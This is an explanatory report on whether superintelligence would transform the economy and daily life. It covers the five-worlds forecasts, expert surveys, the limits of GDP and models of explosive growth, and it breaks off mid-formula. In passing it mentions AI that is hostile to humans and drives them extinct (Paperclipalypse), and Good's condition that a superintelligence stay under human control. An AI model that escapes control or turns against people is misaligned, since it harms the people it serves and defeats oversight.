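# Would superintelligence make the economy and daily life unrecognisable, and would buying things still matter?

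## What exactly is being asked?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or large organisation at nearly every task. Nobody has built such a system. People who expect someone to build one disagree about what it would do to the economy and daily life. Many writers on AI foresee a world that nobody alive today would recognise, while most economists surveyed expect growth to stay within its historical range.

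If a woman needs a winter coat ten years after the first superintelligence, people disagree about whether she will go to a shop, compare the prices of two coats and pay for one.

If Michael Dickens (2026) is right in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, a world with superintelligence would almost certainly not have coat shops. Dickens is writing for animal-welfare campaigners who treat AI as a powerful but normal technology, like the steam engine. He thinks the only plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligence makes the world "radically weird", with molecular nanotechnology, digital minds and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture most of a star's energy).

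*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from the same online forum, disagrees, at least about the price. It argues that money will persist unless a single AI does all the economic planning. There will be prices wherever many parties trade with each other, and even vast abundance is finite, so something has to allocate it. The essay adds that there should be prices "even if humans do not see them or interact with them", so on this view the coat would have a price, though the woman might never learn it.

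So "would she still go shopping?" is several questions at once.

### Four claims

At least four different claims hide in the idea that superintelligence would make the world unrecognisable:

- Output would grow very fast. Within a few years the world would be many times richer, and perhaps the woman too.
- Something else would replace markets and property, so that nobody sells her the coat.
- Daily life would change. She doesn't go out to look for a coat, and perhaps nothing else in her week looks familiar either.
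- Buying would lose its point. She could pay for a coat if she liked, but having the money, or making the choice, would no longer do much for her.

Any of these can be true while another is false.

People could still buy and sell things after explosive economic growth. Suppose output doubles every year for ten years, which makes the economy about a thousand times its old size. A concert hall with two thousand seats gets no bigger, and the singer can still only be in one place on Saturday night. If twenty thousand people want to hear her in person, the organisers can still sell tickets, probably for a great deal of money.

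Daily life could also change while the economy grows slowly. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve, however good we get at everything else. An economy could then automate a great deal and still grow slowly. But software that can search, haggle and pay is a much smaller achievement than superintelligence. Households could hand it all their shopping, and spend their Saturdays differently, in a year when national income rises by two per cent.

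Markets can also continue without human consumers. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a battery company that ultimately exists so that a suburban mother can buy a car and drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its employees with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent business-running program. Each step makes sense for the shareholders. If this went far enough, machine-run firms would still charge prices and make profits, but they would trade with each other and have no human customers. Anyone who argues that life would stay familiar because markets would survive has to address this case.

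The opposite combination, in which the institution of buying disappears but daily life stays much the same, is odder but just as coherent. A central planner could own every coat in the country and keep the shops open because people like to browse. The woman could still spend her afternoon trying on three coats, then take one home without paying.

Some people think the institutions would fall well before superintelligence. One commenter on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* considers an AI that only matches a human at the 99th percentile but runs very cheaply in any number of copies. They expect close to 100% unemployment at a minimum, and think that government as we know it would probably cease to exist. But a society with no jobs might still have courts, taxes and food inspectors, so the prediction about government needs a separate argument.

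### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task a human can do. Authors differ on whether that includes physical tasks done through robots, and some use a less demanding definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

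Their bar for superintelligence is far higher. They roughly imagine a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because with later technology the experts could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer. But they call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and do not take it for granted that it could cure ageing or build Dyson spheres. Dickens includes Dyson spheres in his list of things to expect. The disagreement over the coat is therefore partly about how much intelligence can do when matter and energy are limited.

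Full automation means that machines can do every kind of productive work, including physical work. A superintelligence confined to data centres would not be enough. It could design a wool coat and plan the delivery route, but a person or robot would still have to shear the sheep.

Prices ration goods. If there are a hundred coats and three hundred people want one, a high enough price leaves a hundred buyers. Prices also carry information. If disease kills half the sheep in one region, wool becomes more expensive. Some customers then choose cotton, and farmers a thousand miles away raise bigger flocks, without needing to know about the disease.

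Money is whatever people generally accept in payment. It lets them trade without barter, compare the price of a coat with a train fare, and earn now to spend later. Money could lose this last use and keep the others. A commenter on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* explains that people who say money won't matter after AGI often mean only that saving up to spend afterwards is a bad strategy. The commenter leaves open whether anybody would still use money then.

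Economists call a thing scarce if people would want more of it than exists when it is free. Scarcity in this sense has little to do with hardship, since seafront villas are scarce too. "Post-scarcity" is a looser term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in *Deep Utopia* for a world in which technology can do all economically valuable work at close to zero cost. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?*, calls the label slightly misleading because land would still be scarce, even if spaceflight added a lot of it, and so would positional goods, which people value because not everyone can have them. Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, goes much further than Bostrom's definition and expects nearly all the present sources of scarcity to disappear.

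These two are closer than they look, because "nearly all" allows for exceptions, and any remaining prices would be on those exceptions. If people want more of even one good than there is, a society has to decide who gets it, but it could use a queue, a lottery or a planner's list instead of prices. Getting from scarcity to money therefore takes a further premise. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supplies one, which is that there are still many separate parties and they trade.

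### Three older answers

The question is older than computers. In 1930, during a worldwide depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high a hundred years later. That is growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, yet Keynes thought it might solve, or nearly solve, the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence that had occupied humans since they first appeared. People would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mostly to keep themselves content, and would come to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

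Keynes's argument depends on dividing human needs into two kinds. We feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, and he thought people might soon have enough to satisfy them. We feel relative needs only because satisfying them puts us above other people, and he admitted that these may be insatiable, since the general level keeps rising. Keynes therefore believed something close to the fourth claim without believing the first. He thought that ordinary growth, if it went on long enough, would remove most of the reason for acquiring and spending money.

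Keynes's growth forecast has held up well, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. According to The Economist, the average working week in rich countries was more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century and is fewer than 40 today. This is the closest thing we have to a test of whether riches alone make people lose interest in earning and buying, and so far they mostly haven't. The test is weak, because a sixfold gain is tiny next to what some people expect from superintelligence, and the relative needs Keynes described might explain why working hours haven't fallen as far as he predicted.

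The statistician Irving John Good supplied the idea of a sudden break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition the novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

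Good wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way". If he meant that literally, we can say nothing about the coat. But he had already imagined a fair amount of it in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected robots to put people out of work and thought the machines would have to be used for economic advice, to make up for the trouble they had caused. He wanted only one such machine to exist, sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations. His guess for the date was 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling and leave us with devices that were only very good at retrieving information. He thought even those would almost certainly transform "trading methods", which is roughly the case of the shopping software in a slow-growing economy.

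Neither Keynes nor Good had a model of how machines that replace workers would affect growth. The economist Robin Hanson built one. He announced a first version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), and the numbers here come from his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He took a standard textbook growth model and added machines intelligent enough to do human jobs. Owners could produce them as fast as demand required, at a cost that halved every two years. The model economy grew by 4.3 per cent a year without these machines, doubling in 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year with them, doubling in 18 months. Wages fell along with the price of computers, possibly below what a human needs to live on, while people who owned a steady share of the capital could become very rich.

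Hanson also tried a version of the model in which customers insist on some services from real humans, for status. The economy then took 27 months to double, and if the human share of output held steady, wages rose along with output. People still pay other people for things in this version, so very fast growth and ordinary market institutions are compatible on paper. But this isn't evidence that markets would survive, because Hanson assumed wages, interest rates and competing investors at the start.

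### Where AI stands in late 2026

Current AI systems are already superhuman in many respects, but Genewein and colleagues think they are not yet general enough to count as AGI, which may come within a decade or less. Their examples of recent AI work include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch (many in a form that a computer can check), and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, and drafted repairs. All of this work is done on computers, and the report doesn't cover progress in general robotics, so it provides little evidence of how close full automation is. Genewein and colleagues are more definite about cost. They estimate that better chips and more efficient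 algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continued for ten years, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand. This is an extrapolation by employees of a company that sells AI, and they acknowledge that the trends might stop sooner. But even if the best systems never improved again, the work they can do now would probably become cheap and commonplace, including shopping on someone's behalf, which is one of the easier tasks.

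Whether superintelligence will arrive and whether humans would survive it are separate disputes. People who argue about prices and shops mostly assume that it will arrive and that humans will survive. The rest of this report does the same, and also assumes that people will still need goods such as coats.

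## What do forecasters mean by a world that stays recognisable?

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described and named five possible futures. They didn't assign probabilities to them, but other people soon did. The five worlds are now probably the closest thing to a shared test of whether the world stays recognisable.

- **AI-Fizzle.** AI runs out of steam fairly soon, perhaps because it costs too much to be worth using for most jobs. It raises productivity somewhat, but people come to see it as they see nuclear power, as a promise that mostly went unfulfilled.
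- **Futurama.** AI brings a revolution as big as the scientific, industrial or information revolution, but no bigger. It does much of the work of human experts for a small fraction of the cost. People still use it as a tool, and most feel no more inferior to it than they do to a car that outruns them. On the whole they are much better off.
- **AI-Dystopia.** The technology is about the same, but the results are bad. Governments and companies watch everybody, huge numbers of jobs disappear, a tiny elite gets rich, and rulers no longer depend on humans who might refuse an order.
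- **Singularia.** AIs improve themselves without needing human data, hardware or energy. They are like a new species, as far beyond us as we are beyond *Homo erectus*, but they are kind to us and supply unlimited abundance.
- **Paperclipalypse.** The AIs are just as powerful as in Singularia, but they are hostile or indifferent to humans, and we go extinct.

In the post's flowchart, if AI doesn't fizzle, the next question is "Will civilization recognizably continue?" "Yes" leads to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and "no" leads to Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

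Aaronson and Barak never define "recognizably", but judging by their descriptions, they seem to draw the line between AI as a tool that people use and AI as an agent with its own goals. They count AI-Dystopia as recognisable even though it has mass unemployment and total surveillance. Singularia, which falls on the other side of the line, could still contain a lot of ordinary life. They joke that its AIs might discover that humans need some conflict, and put everyone in a simulation of Twitter as it was in 2020. An AI that can do that could presumably also keep shops open if it thought shopping was good for people. The flowchart question is therefore mostly about who is in charge, and a person could answer no to it and still expect to see familiar streets.

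The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged inside one of three existing worlds. People who would love being cyborgs can file it under Singularia, people who would hate it under AI-Dystopia, and everyone else under Futurama. A drastic change to the human body can therefore belong to either a recognisable world or an unrecognisable one. Another commenter pointed out that the flowchart has no box for a world more like Robin Hanson's, where civilisation changes fast and dramatically but the result is so mixed that people disagree about whether it is good.

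### The odds on the five worlds

By July 2025, 230 people had entered odds on *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone. The question is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. Traders on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* bet play money on the same five worlds, but their question runs until 2150. The table gives the Metaculus odds from July 2025 under 2050 and the Manifold odds from December 2025 under 2150, in per cent.

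| World | By 2050 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8 | 10 |
| Futurama | 27.1 | 36 |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7 | 9 |
| *Recognisable worlds together* | *63.6* | *55* |
| Singularia | 20 | 38 |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5 | 7 |
| *Unrecognisable worlds together* | *36.5* | *45* |

Forecasters on both Metaculus and Manifold have mostly leaned towards a recognisable world, though the odds shift somewhat. By August 2025, Metaculus had 245 forecasters, who put Futurama at about 30 per cent, AI-Dystopia at 26 and Singularia at 18. On Manifold, the recognisable worlds together stood at only 50 per cent in April 2025.

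These odds don't imply that superintelligence would leave the world recognisable. AI-Fizzle contains no superintelligence, and Futurama doesn't really contain one either, because its AIs are superhuman only in some domains and people still use them as tools. A forecaster who is certain that superintelligence would change everything, but sees a 36 per cent chance of it arriving by 2050, would give the recognisable worlds 64 per cent, almost exactly what the Metaculus crowd gave them. Michael Dickens, who thinks that AI progress either slows down or makes the world radically weird, could give the same odds.

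The way the question divides up the future may also push the number up. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* warned traders about a known bias in which people give an outcome more total probability when it is split into many options and its rival is left whole. The five-worlds question offers three recognisable futures and only two unrecognisable ones, though it could easily have offered the same number of each. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects the forecast.

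Then somebody has to decide who won. Manifold's moderators will do it in 2150, and the only rule is their opinion. Traders have already found cases that the five descriptions don't settle. One asked what happens if there are several gods, "some benevolent and some less so". Another asked whether it counts as AI-Fizzle if a world war stops people from ever building superintelligence. There is also the problem of whose recognition matters. A moderator born in 2110 will recognise her own civilisation perfectly well, while someone from 2026 might not last an afternoon in it. (If Paperclipalypse wins, no moderator will be around to say so.)

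None of the traders can expect to be alive for the payout. When one asked what the point of betting was, another answered that you might expect the perceived probability to rise later. So the price partly reflects what traders expect other people to believe.

Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* is a second market on the same worlds. Its creator admits that it is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when choosing the winner, which is circular. If none of the worlds fits, the creator plans to pick the closest. The odds of Paperclipalypse were 30 per cent on one occasion and 9 per cent on another, while the combined odds of the recognisable worlds only moved between 51 and 57 per cent. Traders were much steadier about whether civilisation would recognisably continue than about what would happen to us if it didn't.

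### From Post-it notes to the rise of humans

The statistician Nate Silver uses a scale rather than a yes-or-no question like Aaronson and Barak's. On his Technological Richter Scale, from the book *On the Edge*, inventions at each level are ten times as powerful as those one level below and about a tenth as common. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's examples in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*: Post-it notes and the video recorder are 6s; credit cards and social media are 7s; cars, electricity and the internet are 8s; and fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are 9s. A 10 starts a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet, and Silver thinks AI would qualify if it displaced humans from their dominant position.

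Silver also rates nuclear weapons a 9, though he grants that people living under a superpower's protection may not notice much effect on daily life. Credit cards did far more to change how people shop, but he rates them a low 7. A technology can therefore score very high without changing what a visitor would see on the high street.

The levels are also loose enough that people can disagree by a factor of ten about inventions that already exist. Silver puts the blockchain among the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz found this so implausible that he ran a poll, and then moved the blockchain down to a low 6 at best.

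A disagreement about what makes a 10 matters more here. Mowshowitz thinks creating things smarter than ourselves is a 10 even if humans keep control of the future and get the outcomes they hope for. He finds it hard to imagine AI reaching 9 and stopping there. He would rate a world with obedient superintelligences a 10, but people in it might still use AI as a tool, which is what makes a world recognisable in *Five Worlds of AI*.

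The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of experts and forecasters, has turned the scale into a survey question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. In mid-2025 the institute asked them to divide 100 per cent among levels 5 to 10, according to how likely they thought each level was to describe AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040. It told them that nobody would ever mark their answers right or wrong, because the question is "inherently subjective", and offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

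The experts gave a 32 per cent chance to level 9 or above, and members of the public gave 22 per cent. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an average chance of 63 per cent for level 8 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a 35 per cent chance of level 8, 24 per cent of level 9 and 11 per cent of level 10, which makes 70 per cent for level 8 or above and 35 per cent for level 9 or above. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave almost the same answers. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If each level really is ten times the last, AI's expected "impact" rose by about 60 per cent, though that figure may not mean much.

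Only level 10 is clearly unrecognisable, and the experts gave it 11 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent for the two unrecognisable worlds on Metaculus. Some of the gap must come from the ten extra years, and some from different people answering a different question. But it matters most that the experts were describing 2040, because their median forecast for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050 (on a definition that covers only non-physical work). Most of them were therefore describing a world that did not yet have AGI, let alone superintelligence.

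The two yardsticks also differ in how they treat a change the size of the Industrial Revolution. Murphy and colleagues list the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, a technology that alters the course of human history. Aaronson and Barak put an AI revolution of that size in Futurama, where civilisation recognizably continues. One person could therefore tell the institute that AI will be a technology of the millennium and tell Metaculus that civilisation will recognizably continue, without contradicting themselves.

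### "Unrecognizable" and "radically unfamiliar"

Steve Newman, a blogger who usually argues that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years, tried to spell out what would have to be true for the long run to be unrecognisable. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* he requires three things:

- AI that can do pretty much anything people can do, at least as fast and as well, including judgement and taste.
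- Robots that are as good, or nearly as good, at physical tasks.
- Better materials and manufacturing, so that we can do more in the physical world with less damage to the environment.

He calls the combination "Richter 10.0 AI" and the period after it the "Unrecognizable Age". He thinks there is a strong case that we will build such AI within 50 years. The first two requirements together come close to full automation, so his definition is much easier to check than "civilization recognizably continues".

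Newman then lists basic assumptions that would no longer hold. We would no longer be limited to Earth's resources. We could manufacture labour, as we already manufacture machines. Skills would be easy to copy, because duplicating an AI takes seconds, while training a surgeon takes years. Change would no longer have to wait for people to retrain. Most of the economy's output might go to research instead of meeting people's needs.

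All five items on the list are about how the economy produces things. None of them covers consumers, courts, marriage or free time.

Every one of these assumptions could turn out false in a world that still has all of those things. Newman himself acknowledges that the new reality may feel natural to people who live through the changes day by day.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a stranger long-run future, which he calls "radically unfamiliar". His example, in *The "most important century" blog post series*, is digital people, who are fully conscious people made of software. They would live in virtual environments and could be copied, sped up, slowed down or reset. They wouldn't need winter coats, except perhaps as decoration. He thinks they could spread through the galaxy, in a civilisation that might be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.

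Karnofsky also points out that the world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms. Business as usual must therefore end eventually, so a forecast that the world "stays recognisable" means little without a date. The controversial part of Karnofsky's view is that the change could come this century.

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century* argues that Karnofsky's claims are too vague and even seem to shift. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "radically unfamiliar". But *The Most Important Century* also offers a sharper test, whether "humans as we know them" are still the main force in world events. This is close to the line between Futurama and Singularia, and to Silver's example of a 10. The test is imperfect, since a virus was arguably the main force in world events for much of 2020,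 but it makes clear that the subject is power rather than consumption.

### Why not just measure GDP?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year for final use. It is a misleading measure of how much the world has changed in exactly the cases that matter here, though it is convenient because statisticians already publish it.

GDP counts what people pay for, so a good that becomes free no longer adds to it. In a village of 1,000 people where each person buys one coat and one doctor's appointment a year, at £100 each, GDP is £200,000. Then an AI starts giving better medical advice for free. Everybody consults it ten times a year, and the doctors retire. The villagers have the same coats and far more medical care, but GDP has halved to £100,000.

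Valuing the 10,000 free consultations at the old price of £100 each would also give the wrong figure, since hardly anyone would have bought ten appointments at that price. GDP would then be £1.1 million, five and a half times what it was before.

New goods cause the opposite problem, because they have no earlier price to compare. Suppose that a year later a company sells every villager a pill that stops joints from ageing, at £50 each. To work out real growth, which leaves out changes in prices, the statistician needs a price for the pill in the previous year, when it didn't exist. If she uses £50, the economy has grown by 50 per cent. If she uses the lowest price at which no villager would have bought it, perhaps £1,000, the economy has grown by 1,000 per cent. In practice, statisticians usually start tracking a new good once it is on sale, so they miss most of what people gained from it.

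Daily life may already have changed, on a small scale, in a way that growth figures don't show. When the Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, asked about AI and growth, Charles Wyplosz of the Graduate Institute in Geneva replied, "Where did social media growth effect go?" Social media changed how people spend their days, yet he can't find its effect in the growth figures. A post-work economy would be one of the biggest possible changes to daily life, but some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, pointed out that real GDP would probably suffer if large numbers of people left the workforce.

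GDP can also grow very fast while daily life stays the same. New machines count as output, so robots that build more robots raise GDP even if no human ever buys anything from them. Newman tells a story about robots multiplying on an asteroid. An accountant who included them in GDP would record explosive growth even if no new shops opened on Earth.

### A checklist, tried out on 1800

A forecaster can break the question into smaller ones instead of looking for one number. Metaculus did some of this in a themed week of questions about the world five years after AGI. According to *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the questions ranged from the percentage of people in poverty to whether nuclear deterrence would still work, but forecasters have less of a track record over such long periods.

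When people talk about a recognisable economy and daily life, they seem to have mostly six things in mind: wages, money, property, states, households and human bodies. We can test this list on a past change by imagining a woman from England in 1800 arriving in England in 2026.

- **Wages.** Farm labourers and servants worked for wages in 1800, so she knows what a wage is. She would have trouble understanding most of the jobs, and would wonder where all the farm workers had gone.
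- **Money.** She has used coins and banknotes. Paying with a phone would take some explaining, but not much.
- **Property.** People still buy land, sign contracts and leave things to their children. But in 1800 a wife's property mostly came under her husband's control, and in the British colonies the law allowed people to own other people.
- **States.** There is still a king, a Parliament, taxes and judges. She could now vote, and she would find that the state pays for her doctor and her old age.
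- **Households.** People still marry and bring up children, though they have fewer of them, and many more people live alone.
- **Human bodies.** Around four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five in 1800, and fewer than one in twenty-five do now. But people still eat, sleep, grow old and die.

All six items still exist in 2026, so by that test the world has stayed recognisable through the largest economic change in history. It fails on most of them if the test is what a person does during the day. Someone who wanted a coat in 1800 would probably have gone to a tailor, sewn it herself or bought it second-hand, and she might have haggled. Now she can order one from bed at a fixed price. Whether that counts as the same activity depends on how detailed the comparison is, and more facts about 1800 won't settle it.

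The same goes for superintelligence, though different items might fail. Hanson's model economy, with its fast growth and competing investors, could lose wages but keep money and property. A society of digital people would lack bodies but could still have markets. For the woman who needs a coat, money and property matter most, and wages matter only if she has no other income.

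## How fast could the economy grow if machines could do all human work?

Economists usually explain a country's output by how many people work, how much equipment they use and how good the technology is. The number of workers is the hardest of these to increase. A coat factory can get another sewing machine within weeks, but another worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If machines could do everything workers do, including physical work, the factory could order more machines instead of waiting for more workers. Most arguments for very fast growth start from this change, and they depend only on full automation, not superintelligence.

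Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if world output in one year is more than 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, recovering from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles in a little over two and a half years. At 3 per cent, roughly the world's recent rate, doubling takes 23 years.

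### Workers made to order

A standard textbook formula for output is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The powers match the way rich countries roughly divide their income, with a third going to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers.

If labour doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Output less than doubles because twice as many people share the same sewing machines. Doubling capital as well multiplies output by another 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so output doubles overall, as it should when the economy becomes two copies of the old one.

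The economist Tom Cunningham put AGI into this formula in an unfinished draft, *Taking AGI Literally*. He uses the stricter definition of AGI, which includes physical tasks done through robots. He starts with 100 million AIs, each equal to one human worker, and supposes that their number doubles every year. The 100 million is roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalents, are likely to exist in 2030, so he is assuming that one chip can do one person's work.

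Cunningham says that if labour doubles every year, GDP will rise by a third each year before capital catches up. The two-thirds labour share he uses gives 59 per cent, so the error makes his case look weaker than it is. He may have used capital's share by mistake, though that would give 26 per cent, not a third.

Another correction lowers growth in the early years. Cunningham puts all the AIs in the United States, which already has about 165 million human workers, and the number of humans doesn't double. In the first year the combined workforce grows from 265 million to 365 million. With fixed capital, output rises by 24 per cent that year, then by 34 and 43 per cent in the next two. Growth approaches 59 per cent only as humans become a small part of the workforce.

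Capital also takes a while to catch up. Suppose the whole workforce does double every year, people invest a fifth of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and capital starts at two and a half times annual output. Growth then begins at about 60 per cent a year, reaches about 80 per cent after five years and gets close to 100 per cent after ten. The delay hardly matters, because by then output is about 350 times its starting level.

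But along the way, capital has fallen from two and a half years' worth of output to less than a third of one year's. The formula allows this because it assumes that a firm can always make up for missing equipment with enough extra workers. In a factory with ten sewing machines, though, the thousandth worker probably doesn't add many coats, however clever she is. Economists who expect slower growth doubt assumptions like this one.

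Erdil and Besiroglu do a more careful version of the sum, in which technology stays fixed and society pays for both the AI workers and the equipment out of what it produces. Growth passes 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing and a rough guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough.

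The result is sensitive to the price of an AI worker. If each cost $50,000, perhaps because it needed a robot body, people would have to save 46 per cent of output. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI workers wear out at much less than 30 per cent a year, which is optimistic if chips need replacing every four or five years. On the other hand, their calculation leaves out the rapid fall in the cost of computing.

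### AI workers who do research

We have assumed so far that technology stays fixed, but some of the AI workers could be scientists and engineers. Unlike a sewing machine, an invention can be used by everybody at once. If one person works out a less wasteful way to cut cloth, every factory in the world can use it.

New ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent. If society doubles its equipment, AI workers and research together, the extra equipment and workers double output, and better technology multiplies it by another 1.25, making output two and a half times as large. That leaves more to invest in the next round, so the next doubling comes sooner.

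By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all the equipment and AI workers raised output by only a little over 60 per cent.

Mathematically, this kind of growth reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. No real economy could do that, so something the model leaves out would eventually stop the acceleration. We can't use the model to predict what that would be or when it would happen.

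Cunningham predicts fast growth from a simpler rule, that productivity growth is proportional to growth in the research workforce. If that workforce went from growing 5 per cent a year to doubling every year, he calculates, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. With compounding the multiple is nearer 14, which would still raise American productivity growth from its post-war average of 1.2 per cent a year to about 19 per cent.

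In a narrower loop, AI systems do research only on AI software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes what happens if research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same. If the algorithms at least double in quality, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can double the quality again. If each doubling of effort gives only half a doubling of quality, successive rounds improve the algorithms by 41, 19 and 9 per cent, and all the rounds together add up to a single doubling. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research are consistent with either outcome, though there is a good chance that the return is high enough to start the loop. Better algorithms alone can't make physical goods, so this loop mainly affects how soon full automation arrives.

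### Robots that build robots

Cunningham assumes in his calculation that the number of AI workers doubles every year. In a fully automated economy, robots would make chips, more robots, and the factories that produce both. The growth rate would then depend on how quickly all these machines and factories could produce a second set of themselves.

Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical output could double roughly every year if robots and chips did the work of people. The estimate is based on the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium producers, for example, might buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers buy the aluminium. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if all its output is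 used to expand it.

He then tries less favourable assumptions. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth hardly changes, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. If he includes the time it takes to put up buildings, output still doubles in well under two years.

For example, a group of factories might have £100 million of machines and make another £100 million of machines each year, after replacing whatever wore out. If the owners install all the new machines, the group doubles in size in a year. If half the output goes to households instead, the group grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder gives the same figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. People today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building factories faster would be of little use because nobody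 is free to run them.

At the maximum growth rate, though, the economy produces almost nothing that a household would want. It makes machinery, materials, energy and factories to make more of them. People get consumer goods such as coats only if someone diverts part of the output to them.

Growth would also be slower than the headline rate in the first few years, because today's economy has very few robots and not many machine tools for making them. Binder models this period and thinks total production would take several years to double, while electricity supply would double in about four years and again in the next two. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so he expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. A coat could become more expensive in the first years after AGI, even if the economy would eventually make a thousand times as many.

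Daily surroundings might also change, though less obviously. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI, interviewed Binder in *How fast is post-AGI growth*. One topic was why a fast-growing economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure. The doubling times imply something like this. If £1 invested in machines becomes about £1,000 in ten years, it is wasteful to spend extra now on a factory roof that will last fifty years.

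In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week. Their sequence starts with AI directing human workers, moves on to machines that copy themselves, and ends with manufacturing that places individual atoms. Weekly doubling couldn't last long, because a year of it would multiply output by more than four million billion. It also depends on technology that nobody has built, while Binder's annual doubling uses the production methods of 2017, so the weekly estimate deserves less confidence.

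Supporters of the argument aren't sure of it either. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson, in a 2021 review, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### The weak-link reply

Most economists who doubt predictions of very fast growth accept the arithmetic behind them. They doubt that machines will do all human work, and they think automating nearly all of it would raise growth much less than one might expect. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

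Charles Jones wrote with Aghion about how growth is limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), he and Tonetti quantify that idea. They treat production as a fixed list of necessary tasks and call the scarce ones "weak links".

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, production follows a fixed recipe. A coat needs two sleeves, so spare sleeves are useless without more coat bodies. If the elasticity is one, the textbook formula applies, and enough of any input can make up for a shortage of another. Between zero and one, extra sleeves increase output by less and less, up to a limit set by the number of coat bodies.

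The sums are easiest with an elasticity of 0.5. Divide the economy's tasks into two halves, let *a* and *b* be the amount of each that gets done, and output is

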